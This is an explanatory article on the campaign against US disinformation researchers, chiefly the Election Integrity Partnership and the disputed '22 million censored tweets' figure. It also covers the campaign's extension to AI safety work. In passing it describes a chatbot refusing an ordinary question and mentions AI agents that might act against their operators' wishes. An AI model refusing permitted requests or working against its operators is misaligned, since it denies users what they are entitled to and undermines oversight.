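# The campaign against disinformation research and its extension to AI safety

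## What disinformation research and AI safety research are

Disinformation research is the study of how false or misleading claims spread online. It includes research on influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns by governments and others to sway opinion. AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. From 2022, Republican politicians, activists and sympathetic journalists in the United States accused disinformation researchers of helping the government to suppress lawful speech. From 2023, some of the same people, along with others, began to make similar accusations about work on AI.

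Critics call the alleged network of agencies, universities, non-profits and platforms the "censorship-industrial complex", after the "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms makers that President Dwight Eisenhower warned of in 1961. Type Investigations, working with MIT Technology Review, found that the idea became popular in early 2023, with an article by Margot Cleveland in the conservative outlet The Federalist and then congressional testimony by the journalists Michael Shellenberger and Matt Taibbi.

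### Researchers, platforms and trust-and-safety teams

Most disinformation researchers work in universities or non-profits. *Seismic Shifts* (Jackson, Adler et al., 2023), a study published by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 31 people in and around the part of the field that deals with elections. Some groups mainly do research, and others do research to support their campaigning. Nearly all also respond to false claims as they spread, for instance by issuing corrections to voters or working with election officials. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition led by Stanford and the University of Washington, also reported posts to the platforms. Some groups had formal partnerships with social media companies, while others only criticised them from a distance. Dealings with government ranged from routine meetings to a strict rule of no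 contact, so an accusation of collusion might fit one group but not another.

The word "disinformation" is hard to use precisely. Jackson and colleagues say it most commonly means a purposeful attempt to mislead, but a researcher looking at a post can seldom tell what its author intended. The Election Integrity Partnership preferred to speak of rumours, which may turn out to be true. Other groups extend "disinformation" to divisive or inflammatory material that nobody could prove false. Conservatives had some reason to be uneasy about this. Dannagal Young, a scholar of political communication at the University of Delaware, told Type Investigations that Russian propagandists had imitated American opinion so well that their posts were hard to distinguish from what Americans might say. A platform looking for foreign accounts could therefore, in good faith, flag opinions that many of its users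 sincerely held.

Some of the work is educational. In 2022 the US State Department paid for Cat Park, an online game for players aged 15 and over that its makers meant as practice in spotting manipulation. The player stirs up anger against a city-funded park for cats, using lurid headlines and doctored images, and then learns that a billionaire started the campaign to buy the land cheaply. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that the activist Mike Benz launched in 2022, described the game as a way to subliminally train young people to treat posts about government corruption as fake news. Although only about 100,000 people had played it by 2024, Fox News used it as an example in criticizing the office that funded it.

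Content moderation is a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Only the platform can take a post down; researchers cannot. Software scans new posts for likely violations, and users and outside groups report others. Staff, contractors or other software then check the posts against the company's rules, and the company chooses a response. The Supreme Court, as quoted in Reason, said platforms "filter, prioritize, and label" what users want to post. EFF, the digital-rights group, also includes recommending and amplifying. People have used "censorship" to mean both labeling a post and banning a user for life, though the two affect a speaker very differently.

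The people who write and enforce these rules usually belong to a company's trust-and-safety team. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What We Do* describes the teams' job as deciding which content and behaviour are appropriate on a service, which covers much besides politics. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and point out that most people in the occupation are not content moderators. Many work on marketplaces, dating apps or smart-home devices, where a fake seller or a hidden location tracker matters more than a false claim about a vote.

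Critics give a different history. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, a post on X, the investor David Sacks (2026) wrote that social media companies created trust and safety teams during "media-generated panics" over Russia and Covid, to censor conservatives and dissidents. But twelve of the people whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed in 2023 and 2024 already had at least 16 years in the field, so they had started by 2008, before either event. The evidence better supports Sacks's account of what the teams did later. Platforms increased their policing of political falsehoods after 2016 and again during the pandemic, when they removed claims about the origin of the virus and many other subjects. Type Investigations, which is critical of the censorship theory, accepts that the companies sometimes went too far.

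### Three kinds of AI work

A company that offers a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot will and will not answer, and these content rules are the closest thing in AI to content moderation. Isackson (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, complained that Google's Gemini refused to answer a question, asked in French, about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a football match. Developers impose such rules partly through safety training, which teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones, and partly through separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Users generally cannot tell which of these produced a refusal, or whether anyone intended it. Isackson's case is therefore weak evidence of a political rule, though it is fairly representative of what annoys people.

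Researchers who work on bias and fairness study whether a system treats some groups worse than others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. That experiment did not involve anyone's speech, but correcting a bias in a model that writes or draws changes what users read and see, and people can reasonably disagree about which output was biased.

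Other researchers study the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. METR, a non-profit in California, times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails half the time. The reasoning is that a system able to work alone for many hours could do more damage if someone misused it or if it acted against its operators' wishes. A model's score on this test does not depend on what it will say about vaccines or elections.

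The public dispute tends to blur the differences between these kinds of work. In the post about a proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, Sacks predicted that the evaluators would bring censorship "far more comprehensive, but also more subtle" than before. A few days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened the whole AI safety field, including METR, to the early "censorship industry".

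The critics are only partly responsible for the confusion. Developers use the word "safety" both for a model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and for its refusal to discuss a politician, and they can train both refusals by the same method. An evaluator who works permanently inside an AI company might also gain influence over matters they were not hired to test. The Foundation's comparison rests more on who the researchers are than on what they study. It presents them as supposedly neutral experts, with friends in government and industry, who seek a say over a powerful technology. Even if the likeness is real, it does not show whether a particular piece of work restricts what anyone may say.

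### What the First Amendment forbids

In American law that question depends first on who did the restricting. The First Amendment forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* explains that it binds federal, state and local officials. It does not bind private companies. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019, reproduced by FindLaw). Two producers had made a film attacking the non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels, and the non-profit later suspended them. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was a private actor, even though New York City had chosen it to run the channels and New York State regulated it heavily. It also held that a government licence or contract does not ordinarily make a private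 body part of the government.

Someone who accuses a company or a private university of censorship therefore has to show that the government coerced it or acted jointly with it. The University of Washington, as a state institution, is bound directly, though a claimant would still need to show that its staff restricted speech rather than studied it. The government can act jointly with a company without ordering it to do anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* (2022) gives the example of railway companies whose drug tests the Supreme Court treated as government searches. Federal rules did not require the tests, but they removed the legal obstacles to them, made the government's preference clear and entitled it to some of the results.

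Such informal pressure is called jawboning, which in these disputes means leaning on a private company to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully restrict itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jawboning in the Era of New Governance* gives the example of a state attorney general who warns a department store that its Pride merchandise might break obscenity law. In testimony to a Senate committee, the law professor Volokh (2025) distinguished between persuading a company by argument, which courts have generally allowed officials to do, and threatening it, openly or by hint. A unanimous Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not make such threats, as CBS News reported. Persuasion and threats are hard to tell apart, and the best-known social media case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, did not settle how to do so. The Court disposed of it in 2024 for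 lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.

Volokh thinks that a rule against coercion alone may be too narrow, which is probably the critics' most serious legal argument. Police who ask a private person to search a room may need a warrant even if they threaten nobody. Airport screeners who happen on a suitcase of cash may tell the police, but a federal appeals court objected to a standing programme that rewarded them for doing so. By analogy, a regular channel through which agencies ask platforms to remove posts might deserve scrutiny that a single request would not. Volokh admits that the analogies are imperfect, because they come from search law rather than speech law, and suggests that Congress could act where courts hesitate.

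The companies also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which views to carry can be protected expression. *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains this point in detail. A law that orders a platform to stop moderating may therefore itself violate the First Amendment. A company's decisions can still be unfair, and someone who lost an account over a defensible opinion had a real complaint whether or not they sued.

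For AI, the same rule leads to different results for different complaints. The Constitution does not stop a developer from training its chatbot to avoid election questions, but an official who threatens the developer until it does so may be breaking the law. A third situation, which worries the lawyer Preston Byrne, is a statute that limits which models anyone may build or publish. His *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), a reply to calls for AI regulation, describes the more sweeping proposals as "draconian government control over speech and publication". The phrase is polemical, but lower courts have protected computer code where it expresses ideas. *Moody* did not decide how far such protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

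### Three senses of "template"

The Foundation for Freedom Online and Sacks both present AI safety as a repeat of the disinformation field. The campaigns against the two fields can also be compared, by asking whether the one against disinformation research served as a template for the one against AI safety. "Template" could mean several things, and each would need different evidence to support it.

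The campaign's "extension" to AI safety could mean deliberate copying, in which people saw that certain methods had worked and used them again. The best proof would be a memo or a public statement of intent. Without one, the evidence would be AI documents that cite the earlier investigations, the same legal theory applied to a new defendant, and the same instruments (subpoenas, records requests, cancelled grants) used in roughly the same order. The proposals before Volokh's Senate committee are an example of such evidence. Among remedies for the jawboning of social media companies, the committee listed barring federal AI programmes, including the former AI Safety Institute, from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing harms". Such a passage shows that its drafters had the earlier dispute in mind, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan.

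Alternatively, the same people and institutions may have moved to a new target. Evidence of this would include shared authors, committee staff, funders and outlets. Tracking names should work fairly well because so few people drove the original campaign. Of the 13,475 accounts on Twitter (now X) that Type Investigations found posting about the censorship-industrial complex, 71 per cent did so only once, while Benz had posted about it more than 440 times by March 2026. His Foundation for Freedom Online and America First Legal, a conservative legal group, obtained government records and used them in reports and lawsuits. Friendly outlets spread the results, and congressional investigations followed. If the same groups repeated that sequence with AI, the continuity would be hard to dispute. Even so, people who sincerely believe that experts are suppressing speech would probably see it in a new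 field without any strategy. The foundation also says that its targets moved, and that some AI safety figures are "regulatory migrants" from counter-disinformation work. Where that is true, the critics were following old opponents into a new field.

The remaining possibility is that similar arguments arose separately. Isackson's began when a chatbot refused to answer a question, which can irritate people who have no theory about the State Department. Signs of independence would include authors with no ties to the earlier campaign, different sources and a different legal theory. A missing citation would be weak evidence, since arguments also spread through podcasts and social media. One tweet sharing Taibbi's testimony on the "Twitter Files", the internal company documents that Elon Musk had given to him and Shellenberger, drew 40 million views. After March 2023 almost anyone who followed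 American politics could have absorbed the argument without remembering where it came from, so the most useful evidence of a separate origin would be a version from before then.

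## The Election Integrity Partnership and the claim of 22 million censored tweets

Much of the early evidence offered for the theory of a censorship-industrial complex concerned the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which critics said had censored 22 million tweets about the 2020 presidential election. The EIP's researchers did publish the 22 million figure, but it was not a count of censored tweets.

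Four organisations ran the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP): the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Most of what is known about the partnership's methods comes from its final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021). The idea for the partnership came from four students whom Stanford had funded to work as volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps to protect election systems. Local election officials had no central place to report false rumours about their voting procedures, and in early summer 2020 the students took the problem to the observatory's leaders. The organisers presented their plan to CISA on 9 July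 and formed the coalition on 26 July, 100 days before the election.

The EIP looked for false information about how to vote, attempts to frighten people away from voting, encouragement of fraud, and what it called delegitimisation, meaning false or misleading claims that cast doubt on the result. It did not cover claims about candidates. Delegitimisation accounted for 72 per cent of its cases, and most of the later argument is about that category.

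### From tip to ticket

Each case began as a "ticket" in Jira, a program that companies use to track requests for technical support. A ticket could cover a single post, a rumour or hundreds of links. The EIP handled 639 tickets within its remit, and its own analysts opened 79 per cent of them. Another 16 per cent came from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that passed on reports from state and local election officials. About thirty came from everyone else, including the civil-rights group NAACP, the Democratic National Committee and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda.

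A junior analyst, often a student, checked that the ticket was in scope, saved copies of the posts and looked for a fact-check by an election office or a news organisation. Senior analysts then traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread. Finally, a manager could "tag" a social media company, which let the company's staff see the ticket and reply to it. Managers were supposed to tag a company only if a post appeared to break that company's published policies. Facebook, Twitter, Google, TikTok, Reddit, Nextdoor, Discord and Pinterest had agreed to take part.

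On 13 October 2020, for example, a civil society group sent the EIP a Facebook post with well-meant advice about marks on ballots that was wrong for some states. An analyst found that people were copying the post word for word on other sites, a more senior colleague tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would know. The EIP closed the ticket once the companies had responded. It tagged outside organisations in only 363 of its 639 tickets, and Twitter in 220.

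### What the platforms did

On 7 December 2020 the researchers ran a program that visited all 4,832 links from the tickets and recorded what an American user would see. Platforms had put a warning label on 21 per cent and hidden 1 per cent behind a warning, and 13 per cent had disappeared. The program detected no action on the remaining 65 per cent. It could not distinguish posts removed by a platform from posts deleted by their authors, so the platforms probably removed fewer than 13 per cent. It also could not detect whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people, so the platforms may have acted on some of the 65 per cent.

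Renée DiResta (2026), who was the Stanford observatory's research manager, wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that almost everything that came down was a threat of violence, a phishing attempt or a fake official account. The EIP's figures only partly support this. Phishing and fake accounts were the most likely to come down, but about half of the links that made unfounded claims about rejected ballots also came down. Those claims could have misled voters, but unlike phishing pages, they were political speech.

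Writers give different totals for the flagged posts because they count different things. The 4,832 links lead to several platforms. Elsewhere in the same report, the researchers give 4,784, apparently after removing duplicates. The total of 2,890, from the Stanford Internet Observatory's March 2023 fact sheet *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, covers only tweets that the EIP had identified as potential violations of Twitter's rules. It is best understood as the Twitter part of the larger count.

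| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 859 million | Tweets about the election that the researchers collected between August and December 2020 |
| 21,897,364 | Tweets from that collection that they later linked to 153 rumours |
| 4,832 | Links in the EIP's tickets, across platforms |
| 2,890 | Tweets that the EIP identified as potential breaches of Twitter's rules |
| About 1,690 | Links with a label, a warning screen or nothing left to see (35 per cent of 4,832) |
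| About 630 | Links that had disappeared, including posts that users deleted (13 per cent of 4,832) |

### A count of rumours

The 22 million figure comes from a separate piece of work. While the analysts handled tickets, the researchers also collected tweets containing words such as "ballot" or "voter fraud", and by 12 December they had 859 million. After the live monitoring ended on 30 November, they sorted their tickets by rumour and picked out 153 that had spread widely or that analysts had marked as high priority. They then searched the collection for every tweet connected with one of them.

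The Election Integrity Partnership collected the 22 million tweets in three ways, to see which rumours had spread furthest and which accounts had shared them. It found 5.9 million by taking the tweets named in tickets and adding their retweets, quotations and replies. It found another 1.1 million through links recorded in tickets. The remaining 14.9 million, about two-thirds of the total, were included only because they matched a keyword search. About a third of the tweets concerned a single rumour, that voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes to Joe Biden.

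A search of this kind picks up people who dispute a rumour as well as people who believe it. The Election Law Blog, a specialist site, made this point when the number became famous. In the EIP's own data, a claim that people were smuggling completed ballots from China into the United States spread further on the left than on the right, because so many users were rebutting it. The total also depends on how many rumours the researchers choose to include. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About The 2020 Election*, a later collection covered 456 stories and 49 million tweets, more than twice the EIP's total. Since a later collection cannot change how much was censored in 2020, such totals do not measure censorship.

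The 2,890 flagged tweets amount to about one for every 7,600 of the 22 million. Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security, told a British parliamentary committee in 2025 that Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of them. That is plausible, although the EIP published that figure for all platforms together, not for Twitter alone. If Twitter's removal rate also matched the rate across all platforms, fewer than 400 of the flagged tweets were gone by December. The comparison with 22 million slightly understates the effect of the EIP's flags, because deleting a tweet also removes its retweets, and some flagged tweets had thousands. But quote tweets and replies stay up, as do retweets of anything Twitter left alone.

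### From "shared" to "censored"

The EIP published its report in March 2021, but few people outside the field took much notice for more than a year, until Mike Benz drew attention to it. Benz had been a speechwriter in the first Trump administration and then, for its last few months, a State Department official responsible for internet policy. Type Investigations traced his interest in online censorship to at least 2016, before the EIP existed, and to an anonymous channel called Frame Game, which in 2018 described censorship as the "keystone issue" for the right. The channel also carried white-identity and antisemitic material. Benz says he made only limited contributions to it, and that it was a project by Jews to win over people who hated Jews.

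In September 2022 his Foundation for Freedom Online gave the conservative outlet Just the News a summary of the EIP's report. Piper and Solomon (2022) wrote there that the EIP had flagged more than 4,800 links "shared nearly 22 million times on Twitter alone". That claim was already wrong, because most of the 22 million tweets contained no flagged link and had no recorded connection to a flagged tweet. The Heritage Foundation's *Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives* repeated it.

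In November, Benz's own report, *DHS Censorship Agency Had Strange First Mission* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2022), listed "22 Million tweets labeled 'misinformation' on Twitter" first among seven measures of censorship. "Labeled" can mean that a researcher put a tweet in a category or that Twitter attached a public warning to it, and most readers would assume the second. Elsewhere Benz wrote unambiguously that the EIP had "throttled" 822,477 tweets about Sharpiegate, the rumour that Arizona poll workers had given Trump supporters felt-tip pens whose ink the counting machines could not read. In the EIP's table, 822,477 is the number of tweets related to that rumour.

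By 1 February 2023, a witness had presented Benz's list to the Kansas Legislature (2023). Benz also gave the number to Matt Taibbi, one of the Twitter Files journalists. DiResta's *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz* quotes Benz as telling him, "EIP censored 22 million tweets, okay?"

Benz knew about the figure of 4,800 but thought it far too low, and he had an argument for counting this way. In his account, the Department of Homeland Security classed election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and CISA later stretched the idea to treat false claims about elections as cyber threats. He said the agency then turned from foreign propaganda to what Americans were saying. Since it could not lawfully police their speech, it relied on the EIP, which pressed companies to ban delegitimisation as a category. Benz argued that such a ban covered every post that repeated a forbidden "narrative",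 whether or not anyone had flagged it.

Some of this has support. Alex Stamos, the head of the Stanford observatory, said at the report's launch webinar that the EIP had been "pretty effective" in getting platforms to act on things they had previously left alone. Piper and Solomon pointed out that the EIP had rated the platforms' policies on delegitimisation as incomplete in August 2020 and comprehensive by Election Day. The links in a ticket were usually only examples, which a company could use to look for more. So 2,890 doesn't fully measure the EIP's influence, and nobody knows how large that influence was.

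But Benz had no evidence that Twitter acted against the 22 million tweets. A new rule allows Twitter to act on posts, but the number of tweets on a subject is not evidence of how many it removed, labeled or hid. In October 2022, the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) noted that many of the false Sharpiegate posts were still online. Benz's larger estimate, that the EIP's work affected at least tens of millions of posts, has the same weakness.

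### The Twitter Files and the hearing

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Taibbi, Michael Shellenberger and other journalists began publishing the Twitter Files that December. At first they wrote mainly about decisions by Twitter's own staff. Shellenberger later said on a podcast that Benz's work had turned their attention from censorship by platforms to censorship by government.

On 9 March 2023 Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before the House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan. Shellenberger submitted 68 pages alleging that a network of agencies and contractors kept blacklists of people they disliked. Taibbi accused the EIP of seeking the "elimination" of millions of tweets. DiResta says Musk passed the allegations on to millions of people. Shellenberger's post sharing his testimony drew more than 2.7 million views.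 Weingarten, a witness at another House hearing that May, cited Benz's report as a source (Weingarten 2023).

The errors came out on 6 April, when Mehdi Hasan interviewed Taibbi on MSNBC. Marcetic (2023), who still thought the files important, wrote in the left-wing magazine The Nation that Taibbi had turned 2,890 flagged tweets into 22 million. Taibbi had also written that the EIP arose in response to the government's abandonment of its Disinformation Governance Board, which Jankowicz led. The Daily Beast's *MSNBC Host Mehdi Hasan Makes Matt Taibbi Squirm Over His Twitter Files* describes Hasan putting this claim to him on air. The government announced and dropped the board in 2022, two years after the EIP began.

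Taibbi's third error was misidentifying the source of a report. A Twitter employee had written that it came from "CIS", the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Taibbi took this for a typo and added an A in brackets, which changed the source to CISA, a federal agency. The mistake mattered because he had testified under oath to the subcommittee that Twitter's messages described reports as coming from CISA by way of the EIP, and that the company therefore saw the two as much the same. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) published the letter in which Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, challenged this testimony. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Journalist threatened with perjury charges by member of Congress after testimony* recorded her letter as a threat against a reporter, and it is hard to see one mistaken abbreviation as perjury.

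Taibbi admitted the mistake about CIS and posted a correction, according to Techdirt's *Mehdi Hasan Dismantles The Entire Foundation Of The Twitter Files*. Mediaite's *Mehdi Hasan and Matt Taibbi Throw Down Over Twitter Files* reports that he maintained the documents were still in the public interest because they suggested bias at a major platform. In *How I Almost Went to the Clink Over One Letter*, Taibbi (2025) has since called the mistake an "alleged error" and regretted conceding it on air. The journalist Lee Fang had already defended him in *MSNBC's Mehdi Hasan Gets Basic Facts Wrong on DHS Content Moderation Partnership*, citing emails that, Fang argued, showed the EIP and CISA working together to flag content. The EIP had never hidden that it worked with CISA. That relationship needs to be examined on its own evidence, but it does not make a non-profit's report a government report.

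### CISA and the "gap"

CISA's part in the EIP's origins is the critics' best-documented point. CISA interns had the idea, its officials heard the plan before the project began, and the EIP wrote that it assembled the coalition "in consultation with CISA". After the election, CISA's director, Chris Krebs, set up a consultancy with Stamos. Stamos and Kate Starbird, who led the University of Washington team, joined a CISA advisory committee in 2021. Most of these ties came after the 2020 election, so they are better evidence of a small and friendly professional circle than of who gave orders during the election.

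The EIP says that CISA sent it no examples of misinformation and that it sent no reports to companies on CISA's behalf. It also says that government lawyers approved the relationship while Donald Trump was president and his appointee ran CISA. The Biden administration therefore could not have directed the work in 2020. This does not answer the constitutional objection, because the First Amendment binds an agency whichever party is in power.

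Officials had some involvement. A CISA task force helped the Center for Internet Security report posts to platforms, and the State Department's Global Engagement Center submitted tickets to the EIP. Techdirt's statement that non-government bodies created basically all the tickets is close to the truth but slightly understates the role of officials, since most of the Center for Internet Security's reports began with state and local officials. Those reports tended to concern practical matters, and they produced half of the EIP's tickets about fake official accounts and four of its nine about phishing. An election office that reports a website impersonating it is not suppressing anyone's opinion, though officials could have used the same channel to complain about opinions too.

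The critics' other main evidence is the EIP's use of the word "gap". The EIP wrote that no federal agency had the authority to deal with election misinformation that came from Americans, and that this left "a critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". It acknowledged that the First Amendment would probably rule out action by law enforcement. Stamos said in a recorded talk that the EIP was trying to fill the gap by doing things "that the government could not do themselves", for lack of money and legal authority. Benz takes this as a confession. According to Piper and Solomon, DiResta spoke at a CISA event in 2021 of "unclear legal authorities" and "very real First Amendment questions". A federal judge later wrote that she had said the EIP was designed to "get around" them, which she denies saying.

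Filling such a gap is not wrong in itself. A newspaper can endorse a candidate, and a private university can complain to Facebook about a post. It would be different if officials had arranged for the EIP to act in their place, even without an order, as with the railway drug tests. The statements about the gap show that the founders knew the legal limit and placed the project outside government partly because of it, but not that CISA chose the targets. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit against the researchers and found no factual basis for the claim that they had coerced any platform to censor the plaintiffs.

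The EIP's defenders have also sometimes claimed too much. The Stanford observatory maintains that the EIP never recommended what action a platform should take. But in August 2020 Stamos told The New York Times that the EIP would quickly report any disinformation it found to the companies and "collaborate with them on taking it down". The companies made the decisions, but the EIP hoped to influence them.

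### True posts and the Virality Project

Conservatives also objected that the EIP flagged things that were true. The EIP found an outside fact-check for only 42 per cent of its tickets, and about half of all tickets concerned an issue that someone had exaggerated rather than invented. One of the most widely shared incidents was a genuine video of officials in Pennsylvania turning away a Republican poll watcher. The EIP objected to posts that presented the video as proof of crimes inside the polling station, and Benz replied that the EIP was ruling on a political interpretation. His objection has some force, because it is much harder to judge whether a true fact is being used misleadingly than whether it is true, and reasonable analysts will disagree. The EIP's definitions also made no exception for humour, so a joke about voting twice could fall under "fraud".

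Even a lawyer on the EIP's side asked how it had decided that a statement was false or deserved a ticket. He asked this when he reviewed the draft report in February 2021, according to Racket News' *FOIA Files*, Taibbi's account of emails that the University of Washington released.

Benz noted that all 21 of the accounts the EIP named as the most prominent "repeat spreaders" of false stories were on the right. The EIP replied that most of the false stories in 2020 came from the right, which is consistent with its retweet counts. In the incidents it studied, influential right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets and left-leaning ones received 1.9 million. The EIP says that it invited both parties to submit tickets, that the Republican National Committee did not reply, and that the Democratic National Committee sent four reports. However, the researchers warned that their data reflected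 the biases of whoever could open a ticket. A rumour that none of those people thought to look for would not be counted, so the data cannot show how much of the imbalance was real.

The question of true posts became more pressing with the Virality Project, which the same four organisations helped to run in 2021 to track rumours about Covid vaccines. Taibbi published an email suggesting that platforms should consider acting even against "stories of true vaccine side effects". The Stanford observatory calls this a distortion. It says the project listed several categories of claim and asked companies which ones interested them, but never asked them to remove posts about side effects. It is unclear from this reply whether true stories were one of the categories. If they were, the critics had a good point, because people deciding whether to be vaccinated have good reason to want to know about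 real side effects. *Stanford's Dark Hand in Twitter Censorship*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, weakened the critics' case by stating that companies took down about 35 per cent of what the Virality Project flagged. That figure comes from the EIP, a different project, and most of it consists of posts that were labelled rather than removed.

### The laptop story

In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter blocked users from sharing the story, citing a rule against hacked material, and reversed the decision within days. Many conservatives saw this as the clearest case of censorship in the election. They had good reason to be angry, because a platform had blocked a newspaper's report about a candidate's family three weeks before the vote.

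The EIP says it had no part in this because the story concerned a candidate rather than the voting process, and the Twitter Files contain no sign that it did. They do show that the Biden campaign could contact Twitter directly. ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) describes a message of 24 October in which one Twitter executive sent another a list of five tweets as "More to review from the Biden team". The reply was "Handled". Archived copies later showed that four of the five tweets contained nude images, purportedly of Hunter Biden, which broke Twitter's rules. Joe Biden was also a private citizen at the time, so a request from his campaign was not government pressure.

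Taibbi acknowledged that both parties could make such requests, but he complained that the left had more ways to be heard because Twitter's staff were overwhelmingly progressive and gave almost all of their political donations to Democrats. That is a reasonable worry about a private company with so much power over public argument, but it doesn't depend on the existence of the EIP.

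## The subpoenas, the lawsuits and the closing of the Stanford Internet Observatory

The EIP's researchers soon lost time, money and in some cases their jobs because of the claim that it had censored Americans. Congress demanded their documents, activists sued them and strangers threatened them. The main lawsuit failed in 2026 for lack of evidence, but the Stanford Internet Observatory had stopped its election research two years earlier.

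### The fight over the tickets

On 12 April 2023, about five weeks after Taibbi and Shellenberger testified, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the observatory. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, had already asked Stanford to hand over documents voluntarily. He now demanded all of the observatory's communications with companies about "the accuracy or truth of content", and set a deadline of 28 April.

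The two sides disagreed mainly over the Jira tickets. Stanford's lawyer, John Bellinger, told committee staff that the university had them but would not produce them, because they concerned only a research project by its students. Jordan replied on 1 June in a letter that the House Judiciary Committee (2023) made public. He set a new deadline of 14 June and warned of "enforcement mechanisms", which can include a committee vote to hold someone in contempt of Congress.

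Jordan had good reason to want the tickets. His committee was investigating whether officials had used a university as a go-between, and it could hardly do that without seeing them. Some tickets had begun with election officials and many had gone to the platforms, so Bellinger's description understated their importance. Jordan also cited testimony that CISA had received an email about an EIP ticket and forwarded it to Twitter, Facebook and YouTube.

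Jordan's evidence that the observatory had taken part in censorship was weaker. He cited Shellenberger's testimony, a tweet by Taibbi, and findings that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri* had proposed to the judge. All came from people already making the accusation. He also wrote that platforms had moderated posts because of the tickets, citing the EIP's statement that Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok had each responded to at least 75 per cent of the tickets in which it tagged them. But a company could respond by saying that a post broke none of its rules, and the EIP had detected no action on about two-thirds of its links.

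The committee obtained the tickets, and in November 2023 its Republican staff published them with a long report, which argued that the federal government had worked through universities to censor political speech it could not lawfully censor itself. The most important new evidence was a July 2020 email in which Graham Brookie, who ran the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, wrote that the partners had set up the EIP "at the request of DHS/CISA". The EIP's own account was that it had only consulted CISA. Brookie was writing at the time, with no reason to exaggerate for Congress, but he wasn't one of the people who had the idea, and he may have been loosely describing a plan that Stanford's students took to the agency. The staff also showed that the EIP had flagged posts by Donald Trump, the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

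DiResta, one of the people under investigation, says the published tickets contain no government demands and no plot to censor. This is consistent with Brookie's email, which is about how the project began. CISA could have asked for the project without directing how analysts handled individual posts. Such a request would still be more serious than the informal contacts the EIP had described.

### Records requests and threats

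Because students had done much of the EIP's first sorting of posts, the investigation reached them too. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the committee had included undergraduates and graduate students in its requests and published their names, which exposed them to threats. In *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, Platformer also accused the committee of leaking document fragments to friendly outlets and misrepresenting the contents.

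As a state institution, the University of Washington must also answer public-records requests, so anyone could ask for the emails of Kate Starbird and her colleagues. Such requests are legitimate, and one turned up the EIP lawyer's awkward question about how analysts had decided what was false. But someone has to find and review the documents each time, even if they contain nothing of interest, and a few determined people can keep a small research group busy for months.

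Starbird told the committee in a recorded interview that she would have given up the work if she had children. She worried about her students, who could see what was happening to her. "This is having a chilling effect, and it's not just me," she said. Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, quotes this testimony and reports that some academics decided not to publish finished papers after their universities said they might not be able to cover the cost of a lawsuit. Only a dozen or so researchers had been sued.

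### *Hines v. Stamos*

The best-known lawsuit began on 2 May 2023, when America First Legal, founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued on behalf of Jill Hines and Jim Hoft. Hines co-directed Health Freedom Louisiana, a group that campaigned against Covid restrictions, and Hoft had founded the conservative website The Gateway Pundit. Both were plaintiffs in *Murthy*. According to America First Legal, its co-counsel was John Sauer, who had represented the states in that case and later became US Solicitor General.

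The defendants included Stanford, Alex Stamos, DiResta, Starbird, Graphika, the Atlantic Council's lab and the Aspen Institute, another think tank. The plaintiffs accused them of conspiring with the federal government to suppress conservative speech, and sought damages for themselves and for a class that DiResta says numbered in the millions. They called the researchers' work "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history" in the first line of their complaint. America First Legal used the EIP's own totals in its announcement, saying the researchers had "surveilled" 859 million tweets and "tracked" 22 million. Those verbs are loaded, but they describe what the EIP did more accurately than "censored" does.

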